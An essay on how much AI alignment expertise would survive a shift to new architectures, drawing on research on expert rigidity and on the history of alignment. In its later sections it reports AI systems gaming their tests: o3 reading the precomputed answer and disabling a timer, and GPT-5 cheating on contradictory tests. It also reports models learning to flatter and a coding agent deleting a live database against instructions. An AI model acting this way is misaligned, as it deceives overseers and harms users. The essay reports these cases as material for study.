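# How much alignment expertise would survive a shift away from transformer language models

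## What alignment researchers know, and what kinds of AI could replace today's

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Most people who work in the field today learned it on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By working with these models daily, researchers have gained a fair sense of what the models will and will not do. It is unclear how much of that knowledge would carry over to a different kind of AI. The question has some practical urgency because several well-funded companies and a group inside Google are trying to build AI that learns, reasons or acts differently from current language models.

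### How a current language model works

A language model takes a text and computes what is likely to come next. It splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Most language models use a layer design from 2017, the transformer, which has two parts. Attention lets each position in the text draw on earlier positions, especially the relevant ones. The feedforward network processes each position separately and holds much of what the model has learned about the world. The model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how both parts behave, and training adjusts them.

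Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token in a vast collection of human writing and other data, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made those predictions better. The resulting model can continue almost any text the way people who write that kind of text would. It is not yet an assistant, and may well follow a question with four more questions, as an exam paper would.

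Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and reward it for producing good answers itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward reflects what people prefer, or what a second model predicts they would prefer. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the model has solved a task, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. Recent models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer.

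Then the developer stops training, copies the weights to its servers and opens the service. After that, every user of a given version uses the same weights, and no conversation changes them. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, describe such models as "largely static after their initial deployment". In their account, a transformer has two memories that update at opposite extremes of speed. Attention takes in every new token and loses everything when the conversation ends, while the feedforward weights keep what they absorbed in training and take in nothing more. They compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but cannot form new ones.

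### Results, intuitions and habits of mind

Someone who has studied transformer language models for five years has tools, such as a program that searches a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and results, such as a measurement of how often a certain model cheats on coding tasks. These are written down or saved as files, and a newcomer can learn them in a week.

The same researcher also has intuitions, meaning fast expectations about how a system will behave, formed by repeated experience with such systems. An experienced person can often guess correctly whether a model will refuse a prompt, which rewording would get an answer, and whether a strange result comes from the model or from a bug in the experiment. Much of this knowledge is never published.

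A habit of mind is a regular way of questioning or testing a system, and it doesn't depend on predicting what the system will do. For example, when researchers with the right habit hear that a training method has removed a bad behaviour, they ask whether the behaviour is gone or the model just hides it in situations that resemble the test.

A change in the underlying technology would affect these kinds of knowledge differently. Tools tend to fail visibly. A program written to inspect attention layers will crash on a model that has none, and somebody will rewrite it. When an intuition fails, researchers get no such signal, and they may stay confident in expectations that nobody has tested on the new system. Habits make no predictions, so they cannot go wrong in this way, though a habit can become useless if the check it calls for is no longer possible. How much alignment expertise would survive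 is therefore mainly a question about intuitions and habits of mind, because their loss would be harder to notice and repair.

Whether an intuition would survive a change in architecture depends on which property of current systems it relies on, and whether the new system keeps that property. For example, researchers expect each new conversation to start clean. If a user spends an hour arguing a model into giving advice it should have withheld, they expect the damage to end with the conversation, and with current models it does. This is because, as Behrouz and colleagues describe, the short-term memory empties and the weights don't change. The expectation would still hold if attention were replaced by another mechanism that empties at the end of the conversation, or if the model composed its answer in a different order or reasoned without words. But if the weights change during use, the hour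 of argument may leave something behind that affects the next user. Products that save notes from one conversation for the next already weaken the expectation slightly, but those notes are text that a developer can read and delete. A change to the weights is a small shift in a very large number of values, and nobody can tell what it means simply by reading them.

### Five possible changes

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests thinking of AI designs as species on an evolutionary tree. Two chatbots have a recent common ancestor. A chatbot and some future AI might have an older one, which could be the transformer, modern deep learning (which he dates to 2010), or the neural networks of the 1950s. The older the common ancestor, the less alike the two would be. The five changes below are ordered roughly from the most recent common ancestor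 to the oldest.

The mildest change replaces the mechanism that moves information between positions. In full attention, each position computes a weighted sum over everything before it, and the weights come from comparing its "query" with a "key" at every earlier position. A text of *n* tokens needs about *n*²/2 comparisons, so doubling the length quadruples the computation. Linear attention and the closely related state-space models keep a running summary of fixed size. Each new token updates the summary, and the model uses only the summary instead of looking back at earlier positions. Computation then grows in proportion to the length of the text, but a summary of fixed size must drop details.

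*On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a hybrid as a model that keeps full attention in some layers, to preserve retrieval from long texts, and uses linear attention in the rest. The models in *FG²-GDN* (2026) follow a pattern from Kimi Linear, a Chinese hybrid, with three linear-attention layers for every full-attention layer. The smaller model has fifteen linear-attention layers and five full-attention layers. Because designers can use full attention in any number of layers, from none to all, there may be no clear answer to whether a given model is a transformer.

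Diffusion language models start from a text that is all blanks or noise and fill it in over several passes, many positions at a time, so the end of an answer can take shape before the beginning. Standard models write one token at a time from left to right, and each token depends on those already written. Diffusion models can learn from the same human writing as standard models.

Another change hides the model's reasoning. A current model works through a hard problem in a chain of thought, writing each step as text and reading it back before writing the next. In latent reasoning, the model carries the intermediate steps in its internal numbers and produces words only at the end or occasionally. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs Pathway, a company that builds such models, said in Lorica's (2026) interview *What Comes After Transformers?* that putting reasoning into words is "not the optimal way"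 to do it. She sees chain of thought as something developers have glued on top of the transformer.

With continual learning, a model's weights keep changing after release. The obvious method is to keep training the model on the new data it receives, but this often causes catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses old skills as it acquires new ones. Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025), in *Introducing Nested Learning*, propose changing the weights in different parts of the network at different frequencies. A transformer has only the fastest and slowest extremes, while their design has a range of memories. Its fast parts follow the current conversation, and its slower parts change less often and retain information for longer. Behrouz and colleagues conclude that a continual learner has no clear boundary between training time and test time, which matters a good deal for alignment.

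The largest change is to an agent that plans with a world model, which is a learned predictor of what will happen next, including what will happen after a given action. The agent can use it to compare the predicted results of several courses of action before it does anything. Fei-Fei Li, who founded the world-model company World Labs, calls "world model" one of the "most overloaded terms in AI today", according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). Some firms use it for software that generates a video-game forest for a player to walk through, and such software need not plan anything. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, uses the term more narrowly, for what lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". LeCun's sense is the one that matters for alignment, because such an agent chooses what to do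 by looking ahead.

The table below shows what each change would do to five familiar properties of current models.

| Change | Pretraining on human text | Written reasoning | Left-to-right output | Fixed weights | Text as the main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-space and hybrid models | stays | stays | stays | stays | stays |
| Diffusion language models | stays | stays, but the steps need not appear in order | goes | stays | stays |
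| Latent reasoning | usually stays | goes, wholly or in part | stays | stays | stays |
| Continual learning | stays as a starting point, or goes | stays | stays | goes | stays |
| Agents that plan with a world model | goes, if sensor data replace text | goes, if the agent compares plans internally | goes where there is no text to write | may stay or go | goes, in favour of actions |

The top row shows that a "post-transformer" model can have no attention layers and still keep all five properties. Engineers would notice the change at once, as would anyone whose tools read attention layers, but a researcher whose expectations came from talking to models and reading their reasoning might notice nothing. What a system learned from, and whether it is still learning, would probably matter more to that researcher than how it carries information from one word to another.

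A system can also change in one respect and stay the same in the rest. A hybrid may write ordinary chains of thought, and a continual learner may be a transformer in every other way. Several changes can also happen together. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, uses "brain-like AGI" to mean a future AI that learns continually and also plans with a world model. The question of whether the intuitions will survive the end of the transformer therefore has to be asked separately for each property.

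### How near the changes are in December 2026

Hybrids already exist. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites several, including Samba, Griffin, Zamba2, Jet-Nemotron and Falcon-H1. Some of the work it cites converts a pretrained transformer into a hybrid. Such a hybrid starts from what the transformer learned from human text, so there is some reason to expect the transformer's behaviour to carry over too. Diffusion language models also exist. Google demonstrated an experimental one, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025.

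Pathway, a small company, is promoting latent reasoning. In August 2026 it published a paper on BDH-CQ, a model with 150 million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that Pathway's researchers tested the model on ARC-AGI, a set of nonverbal puzzles from 2019 that require the solver to infer a rule from shapes, and that they put its running cost at up to eleven times lower than that of a leading OpenAI model. Such puzzles suit a model that reasons without words, so the results are little evidence of whether the method would also work for an assistant that has to discuss contracts or write software. Researchers formed their intuitions on assistants of that kind.

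Google has published the most detailed work on weights that change in use. In November 2025 Behrouz and Mirrokni presented Hope, an architecture that modifies itself as it runs. They reported that it predicted text better than standard transformers and modern recurrent models, but called it a proof of concept. In June 2026 Behrouz and colleagues followed it with a method called sleep. The model takes in new data while awake, then reworks what it has while asleep, when it receives little or no new data. During sleep, it first activates fresh parameters and transfers recent knowledge into them from the faster-changing parts of the network, with a smaller version of the model acting as teacher to a larger one. Then comes "dreaming", in which the model generates practice material and trains on it by reinforcement learning, without human supervision. Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented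 the idea to a wider audience on 27 October 2026. It still describes deployed language models as largely static, which suggests that Google Research regards continual learning as a goal rather than current practice.

Richard Sutton wants to go much further. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, and in July 2026 he and his former student Khurram Javed left John Carmack's company Keen Technologies to start Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes his opinion that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need a thorough reworking. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the goal is a trillion-parameter mind that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. The founders base this on what they call the big world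 hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep correcting. Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable".

Oak Lab's planned design is called OaK, short for "options and knowledge", where an option is an action that extends over time. The agent would build an internal model of its environment and use it to predict the long-term results of its actions, as 钟 (2026) explains in *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. Oak Lab is therefore pursuing both continual learning and planning with a world model.

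Google and Oak Lab both use the term "continual learning", but they mean different things by it. Google's researchers start from a language model and want it to keep what it knows while it learns more, partly from data it generates itself. Oak Lab's Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake" and want agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us". If Google's approach prevails, researchers would no longer have fixed weights to work with, but the system would still be built on human writing. Oak Lab's approach would remove that foundation too, and it is the best reason to expect an AI to resemble the people whose texts it learned from.

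LeCun's company is the best funded of the ventures described here. He left Meta after twelve years as its chief AI scientist to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) in Paris. AMI raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion in March 2026, when it was less than three months old (Bloomberg, *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding*, 2026). Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun considers language models useful and good at handling sequences of symbols, but argues that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

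AMI plans to change both what its models learn from and what they predict. In a company statement reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026), AMI grants that predicting the future piece by piece has worked astonishingly well for language. The method does badly on camera recordings, though, because much of what they contain is unpredictable. AMI's models are meant to learn abstract representations of sensor data that leave out the unpredictable details, and to make their predictions at that level. In another statement, quoted in EDB's *AI godfather raises S$1.3 billion for startup*, AMI says its systems will predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan sequences of actions, "with an emphasis on safety and reliability". It is less clear what AMI will sell. In September 2026, Begeek's *World models* (2026) reported that the leading world-model companies said so little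 about their products that even some of their partners and suppliers did not know exactly what they were working on. Begeek interprets this silence as a strategy, because naming a market early attracts competitors, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is hiding its product or does not have one yet.

Alexander tries to estimate timing without relying on money or announcements, which are poor evidence for it. His essay answers people who say the danger is remote because language models will never become AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across the board) and a new paradigm is necessary. He grants that a new paradigm is necessary and asks how long it should take. He uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the middle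 estimate for the next advance of that size is nine more years, and Alexander gives a 25% chance that it comes within three years.

Let *T* be the years since the last advance, and suppose that the present is a random moment in the whole wait between two advances. The fraction of the wait that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between zero and one. The next advance comes within *t* more years if that fraction is larger than T/(T + t), which has probability 1 − T/(T + t), or t/(T + t). With *T* = 9 and *t* = 3, this is 3/12, or 25%. Alexander gives a 25% chance of an advance as large as modern deep learning within five years. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old in 2026, so the formula gives 5/21, or about 24%.

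The rule's estimate depends heavily on which milestone one measures from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes RLHF in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. For another advance like chain of thought, *T* is two years and the 25% point is only eight months away. For an advance on the scale of the multi-layer perceptron of 1967, the 25% point is almost twenty years away. The rule doesn't determine which comparison is right, so people who disagree about how novel AGI must be will each get the estimate they expected.

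The formula also makes a strong assumption that we are observing at a random moment. A week after the transformer appeared, it would have given even odds of an equally large advance within the following week. The rule is meant for people who know only how long they have waited, and researchers in the field know more. Alexander considers one thing they might know, that the easy discoveries may already be gone. He replies that the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented pace and that AI will soon add to it, and he concludes that Lindy's law, if anything, overstates the wait. He may be right, but his conclusion is a judgement about two opposing trends, and the formula doesn't support it.

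Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. Alexander thinks the gap would be shorter for a successor, because most of that time went into scaling up and the computing power now exists. But he also thinks the leading laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better, so a successor could go unused for years. If progress did stall, he expects "a few months of confusion" while the laboratories try existing proposals, after which progress would resume at the old pace. If he is right, alignment researchers might wait a long time for the change and then have only those few months to find out which of their expectations still held.

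## What happened to experts when the rules of their field changed

Psychologists who study how experts cope with change have mostly used games, because an experimenter can easily change the rules of bridge but not those of medicine. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on alignment researchers, but their field has also changed. In 2017 most of its experiments used game-playing programs and simulated robots, and by 2022 most used language models. Enough time has passed to see which of the older ideas remained useful.

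### When an intuition deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman became known for showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong. Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who have no time to compare options but usually choose well anyway. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two reported that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a stored pattern, which supplies the answer. A chess master has perhaps 50,000 to 100,000 such patterns.

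On this view, people can develop skilled intuitions only if their environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and they have practiced for a long time with quick, unambiguous feedback. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although at first they could not explain how. Researchers interviewed them about particular cases and found cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few of these cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse with twenty years on an adult ward might have misread them.

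Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this kind of skill. Kahneman and Klein point out that people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is bad, and that a skilled intuition feels no different from a guess. They recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning it. They also warn of "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. For example, an auditor may be good at judging accounts receivable but bad at judging signs of fraud.

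Alignment researchers probably have this kind of fractionated expertise. Someone who rewords prompts all day sees each result in seconds and can go through thousands of cases in a month. The same person may also have views about what a far more capable system would do if nobody could check its work, but no feedback has ever corrected those views. By Kahneman and Klein's test, the expectations about prompts are the trustworthy ones. But they also depend most closely on the regularities of current models, so a new kind of model could make them unreliable first.

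Klein adds, more hopefully, that real experts are good at noticing when a case fits no familiar category. A doctor may realise that a set of symptoms matches nothing and start a deliberate search. But this only helps if the case looks unusual. If conversation with a new system were as pleasant as with the old ones, a researcher would have little reason to be suspicious.

### Bridge, chess and tax law

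In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg ran the best-known experiment on changed rules. Experts and novices played bridge against a computer, which made the game easy to alter. Some changes were superficial, such as new names for the suits. Another changed the game's deep structure by giving the lead to whoever had played the lowest card in the previous trick, instead of to the player who had won it. Bridge experts plan several tricks ahead around who will have the lead, so this change ruins plans that novices don't make.

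*Inflexibility of Experts*, by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, describes bridge research in which experts had more trouble than novices adapting to deep changes, while surface changes to how the game looked hurt the novices more. *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters* (Kilov, 2020) summarizes the research more harshly, saying that experts suffered more than novices from any change of rule. The two accounts disagree only about surface changes.

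Bilalić and colleagues note that experts still won more often than beginners in the altered game. Suppose an expert's score falls from 90 to 70 and a novice's from 40 to 35. The expert has lost four times as many points but still scores twice as high. An alignment researcher could similarly lose much of their expertise in a change of architecture and remain more useful than a newcomer.

If the comparison holds at all, replacing attention in a chatbot with a running summary is like renaming the suits in bridge, and letting the weights change during use is more like changing who leads. Researchers plan around fixed weights without thinking about it, as bridge players do with the rule for who leads.

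Bilalić and colleagues object to the bridge experiment because changing the rules creates a new game. Bridge experts are not experts in that game, so their difficulties don't prove that expertise makes people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues instead kept the rules the same and looked for rigidity within the expert's own field, using the Einstellung, or "set", effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated this effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. He gave people five puzzles that could all be solved by the same long method, then two that also had a much shorter solution. More than 80% missed the shorter solution. He then gave them a puzzle that could be solved only by the short method, and 64% failed it. In a control group that hadn't done the first five puzzles, 5% failed.

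Chess players show the same effect. Pertti Saariluoma gave one group of players positions with a familiar solution and a better, less familiar one. Only 11% of the solutions they chose were the better one. For a second group, he moved one piece so that the familiar solution no longer worked, and 69% of the players found the better one. Each group had only six players, but the difference is large. Bilalić and colleagues found that a familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about that of players three standard deviations weaker, but stronger players were less affected.

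Experts have trouble noticing this effect in themselves because the familiar method still produces an answer. This may be the more worrying result for alignment. Researchers will look for another test if one fails outright on a new system, but they have no reason to look if it returns a plausible number, even one that no longer measures what it used to.

Kilov collects similar cases from working life and sport. Experienced accountants did worse than novices at applying a new tax law that made an earlier rule on deductions obsolete. Professional baseball hitters, who regularly hit balls faster than 153 kilometres per hour, could not hit a softball champion's slower pitches because the field and the pitching style were different. Kilov also notes that a chess player who relies on one opening can stop being an expert without any change of rules, if somebody publishes an effective answer to it.

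Researchers debate how much of this rigidity is inevitable. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, Dane proposes that it depends on experts' working environment and where they direct their attention, as well as on how expert they are, and argues that they can avoid it. If so, a researcher who regularly works with several kinds of model should be less prone to rigidity than one who has spent five years with a single family of chatbots. This prediction comes from a theory, and alignment researchers have not tested it on themselves.

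### Scientists who change topic

Games may exaggerate the problem, because a bridge player meets the new rule without warning, whereas a scientist can read for a year before changing subject. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues measured what happens to scientists who change subject, using more than 25 million papers and over a million US patents.

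The pivot measure compares the journals in a paper's reference list with the journals that the same author cited in earlier work. Each set of references is represented as a list of counts, with one entry per journal. If the two lists are *a* and *b*, the size of the pivot is 1 − (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|). It is 0 for an author who keeps citing the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 for an author who cites none of the old ones. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, has a pivot of 0.5.

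Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were high-impact, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and has grown over the past five decades.

The penalty might partly reflect who pivots, since scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to move and might have written weak papers anyway. Hill and colleagues tried to address this by looking at moves prompted by events the scientists hadn't chosen. Some scientists had to move when a journal retracted someone else's paper that they had been building on. Many others moved in 2020 because of COVID-19. The penalty appeared in both groups. COVID papers attracted many citations, but those by scientists whose earlier work was far from the subject attracted fewer than those by scientists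 already close to it.

These tests make it less likely that weak scientists explain the whole effect, but they don't show that people who move do worse science, because citations also depend on whether readers know the author, and a newcomer has no reputation in the new field. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of the working-paper version, the reviewer praised the data but thought the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result. The reviewer also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and wanted more on the benefits of pivoting.

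The result is also hard to apply to alignment because Hill and colleagues studied individuals who moved into fields where other people were already established. If AI changed, the whole alignment field would have to move together, and its researchers would have few established people to compete with. A measure based on the top 5% of papers cannot detect a loss that everyone shares, because some papers will be in the top 5% however poor the field's work becomes. The study is good evidence that expertise is tied to a particular area, but it provides little evidence of how a field performs when all its members are newcomers at once.

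### What language-processing researchers remember

The whole field of natural language processing, the study of getting computers to handle human language, has changed its methods several times. Researchers wrote grammatical rules by hand until statistical methods displaced most of that work in the 1990s, and neural networks later displaced the older statistical methods. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with 26 researchers about what these changes had been like. The interviews lasted about an hour each and ran from November 2022 to May 2023, a period that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

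The researchers described a cycle in which people respond to an important paper by rushing to apply the new method to everything, which one of them called "land grab stuff". People turn seriously to the method's problems, including its biases and whether anyone can interpret it, only when the easy results run out. If the cycle repeats, the months of confusion that Alexander expects would be followed immediately by the rush, when studying flaws has the least prestige.

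The interviews also suggest that fields lose knowledge quickly. In 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One researcher complained that whenever a technique shows promise, "everything else gets abandoned". Another described colleagues from linguistics who had left because the focus on machine learning made them feel alienated. The number of people publishing at the field's main venues grew from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, and a senior researcher said that most reviewers are now too junior to have seen the effort that went into earlier papers.

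New tools cut the time students needed to become productive from six months to a few weeks. But one teacher stopped asking students to build methods from scratch as a way to understand them, because the methods had become too complicated. So a shift can make a field more productive while fewer of its members understand its methods.

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications in the area, most of whom had stayed and done well. The linguists who left appear only in one interviewee's recollections. They are the ones who would know if a shift had made some people's expertise worthless, and the study could not include them. The interviews show how a community reorganises itself, but no one measured whether the judgements of those who stayed were right.

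### Alignment before language models

In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which set much of the field's agenda for the next few years. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its designers hadn't specified that vases matter, or cover up a mess instead of cleaning it. Researchers studied such problems with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the reward it receives. The agents they studied played video games or moved simulated bodies, and were not trained on text.

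The most successful idea from the period came out in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on human preferences. They showed a person two short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If the reward model's scores for the two clips add up to *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

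*e*^*R*₁ / (*e*^*R*₁ + *e*^*R*₂).

Equal totals give 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. The agent then trained on the reward model's scores while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, though a backflip is very hard to define in a formula, even if it is easy to recognise. On Atari games, the method needed human judgements on less than 1% of the agent's play.

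Training on human comparisons survived the change to language models almost intact. In 2019 researchers at OpenAI replaced the video clips that people had been comparing with pieces of text. By 2022 they had used the method to train InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, and people preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the untuned GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The method, now called RLHF, is probably the most widely used technique that alignment research has produced. It carried over because it needs only two outputs, whatever produced them, and a person who can say which is better.

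A weakness of training on human approval also carried over to language models. In the original 2017 project, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. Language models trained on human approval learned to flatter, which anyone who had taken the robot hand's failure seriously had good reason to expect.

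Gridworlds carried over less well to language models. These are tiny environments, like board games, in which an agent moves one square at a time. In 2017 Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published eight of them, each built around one safety problem, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is absent. Each had a reward that the agent could see and a hidden score for what the designers wanted. In one, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a box into a corner from which nobody could recover it. Leike and colleagues described such environments as minimal safety checks, reasoning that an algorithm that misbehaves in a simple world is unlikely to behave well in a complicated one. The two standard algorithms they tried did badly. But nobody would train a language model from scratch in a gridworld, so the tests were of little use to people building chatbots.

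Measures of side effects faded along with them. Around 2019, Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed one of the best. They gave the agent a set of extra goals, which could be random, and compared how well it could achieve each one after an action with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty for action *a* in situation *s* grew with the sum of |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, nothing)| over these goals, where *Q*ᵢ is how well the agent could then do at goal *i*. Smashing a vase changes what the agent can achieve afterwards, so the agent is penalized even if no one has mentioned vases.

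The idea is elegant, but it needs an agent that can estimate these values and a clear definition of doing nothing, and both are hard to get with a language model. It also seemed less necessary, because a model that has read a large part of the internet already knows that people dislike broken vases. But the concern from 2016 remained. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing. By then, developers usually responded to such accidents by limiting what an agent could access, and the mathematics built for the problem had found little use.

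### The return of specification gaming

Specification gaming means earning a high reward in a way the designer did not intend. In the most famous example, from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, which gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind kept a public list of dozens of such cases.

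For a few years after language models took over, the example of the boat driving in circles seemed outdated. Pretraining taught models to imitate people, who seldom behave that way, and developers added only a modest amount of reward training at the end. In 2022, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the problem remained. If a model trains too hard against a learned reward model, its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers begins to fall. But developers could stop training early, and it was easy to think that only simple agents in simple environments cheated so blatantly.

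Then developers began to train models heavily on tasks that a program can check, and models began gaming their scores again. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the clearest early measurements in June 2025. On a set of research-engineering tasks, OpenAI's o3 model gamed the scoring in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%. In one task, it was supposed to write a faster piece of code. Instead, it searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already computed, returned that answer, and disabled a mechanism the timer needed to measure its speed properly. On a broader set of software tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the rates might differ because the research tasks let the model see exactly how the scoring worked.

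One difficulty in measuring how often models cheat is deciding what counts as cheating. In October 2025, Ziqian Zhong, Aditi Raghunathan and Nicholas Carlini removed this difficulty in ImpossibleBench by altering the automatic tests for coding problems to contradict the written instructions. No solution that followed the instructions could pass, so every pass was a cheat. On one version, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time.

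The return of specification gaming is a reason not to sort ideas by the architecture they came from. GPT-5 has much more in common with GPT-3 than with the agent that drove the boat, but reward plays a larger part in its training than it did in GPT-3's, and specification gaming returned as reward's role grew. An agent that learned mainly from reward might game its specifications even more often.

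### Did language models refute the older arguments?

Before language models, many arguments about alignment began from how hard it is to say what people want. In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, imagined a machine that grants wishes literally. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building asks the machine to get her far away from the building, and the machine blows it up, throwing her body clear. Adding conditions to the wish doesn't solve the problem, because the man would have to list everything he cares about.

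GPT-4 can respond sensibly to a request to get someone's mother out of a fire without being told that she should survive. In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that this was real evidence against the older view. He accepted that its defenders had always expected a very intelligent machine to understand human values, but said they had also thought it would be very hard to produce a usable statement of those values that developers could inspect and apply. Developers could now, he argued, describe an outcome to a language model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He thought people should be less pessimistic about the whole problem if this part had turned out easier than expected.

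Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that Barnett had misread them. They said the hard part had always been making a machine care about human values, and that the burning building story was about how complicated those values are, which is still true. They also doubted that a judgement good enough for everyday cases would stay good if a powerful system searched for whatever scored highest on it, as Gao and colleagues' models had done on a small scale.

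People who side with Barnett point out that developers already connect language models to robots, which then carry out ordinary instructions sensibly. They argue that a theory that made this look difficult must have got something wrong. Yudkowsky's side can respond that the trouble starts when systems make plans that people can't supervise. The disagreement then depends on whether methods that work on small systems keep working as systems grow. If they do, alignment is an engineering problem, and researchers can find faults early and with few resources. But if the most capable systems need methods that can't be tried on weaker ones, success so far is weak evidence that those systems can be aligned.

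For its report on o3, METR asked the model, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour matched what the user had intended. It answered no ten times out of ten, so it could tell what the user wanted but had done something else. This supports Yudkowsky and Bensinger's distinction between knowing what people want and caring about it, though cheating at a coding task is much less serious than the disasters they have in mind. Barnett seems right that the field had expected to spend years on a difficulty that pretraining largely removed.

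Whichever side is right, Barnett's good news depends on training models on human text. Language models learn what people value from the enormous amount people have written about it. An agent that learned from its own experience, the kind Oak Lab plans to build, would not start with that information, and it might again be reasonable to worry about the wish-granting machine.

### A forecast from 2018

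In 2018 Jon Gauthier, who worked on language and machine learning, came back from a safety workshop unsure whether the work he had seen there would last. He compared it to urban planning in the 1890s, when New York had more than a hundred thousand horses and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have looked for better ways to remove the manure. Then cars replaced the horses, which ended the problem, made its solutions obsolete, and brought new problems such as exhaust fumes and drunk drivers. Gauthier thought that current safety work might be tied to its paradigm in the same way, because either its problems would cease to matter or its solutions would no longer fit.

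Gauthier listed nine assumptions of the machine learning of his day and expected most of them to be obsolete within decades. Eight years is too short to judge that prediction, but the results so far are mixed. Models still learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, and companies still train a model before deploying it, which was the first assumption on his list. Other assumptions have weakened. He doubted that systems would always work on separate tasks, each with its own objective, or that designers would always specify in advance what an agent's actions do. A language model takes on whatever task the user types, and one that writes and runs its own programs can do things its designers never listed.

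Gauthier's forecast did well on gridworlds and side-effect measures. Those solutions were tied to their paradigm, and when side effects came back, developers dealt with them differently. He had compared this to horses and cars, which both run people over, though only cars were fitted with airbags. His forecast did worse on his own example, the problem of specifying rewards on a large scale. He suggested that this problem would matter only if several of his assumptions held, including that designers would specify the effects of actions. That assumption weakened, but work on the problem became more important than ever, in the form of RLHF. Several people who read a draft had told him that such work might transfer. He agreed about the most philosophical parts and was unconvinced about the rest, but the part that transferred best was engineering.

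### From one shift to the next

The fraction of ideas that survived after 2018 is not a reliable estimate of how many would survive another shift, because it comes from a single case and because people have forgotten many of the ideas that failed. The history also mostly covers published ideas. A new architecture would put researchers' intuitions about model behaviour at risk, but there is no record of how well people who had spent years with Atari agents could predict the behaviour of GPT-3. Most of today's researchers joined later and have never had to replace their intuitions.

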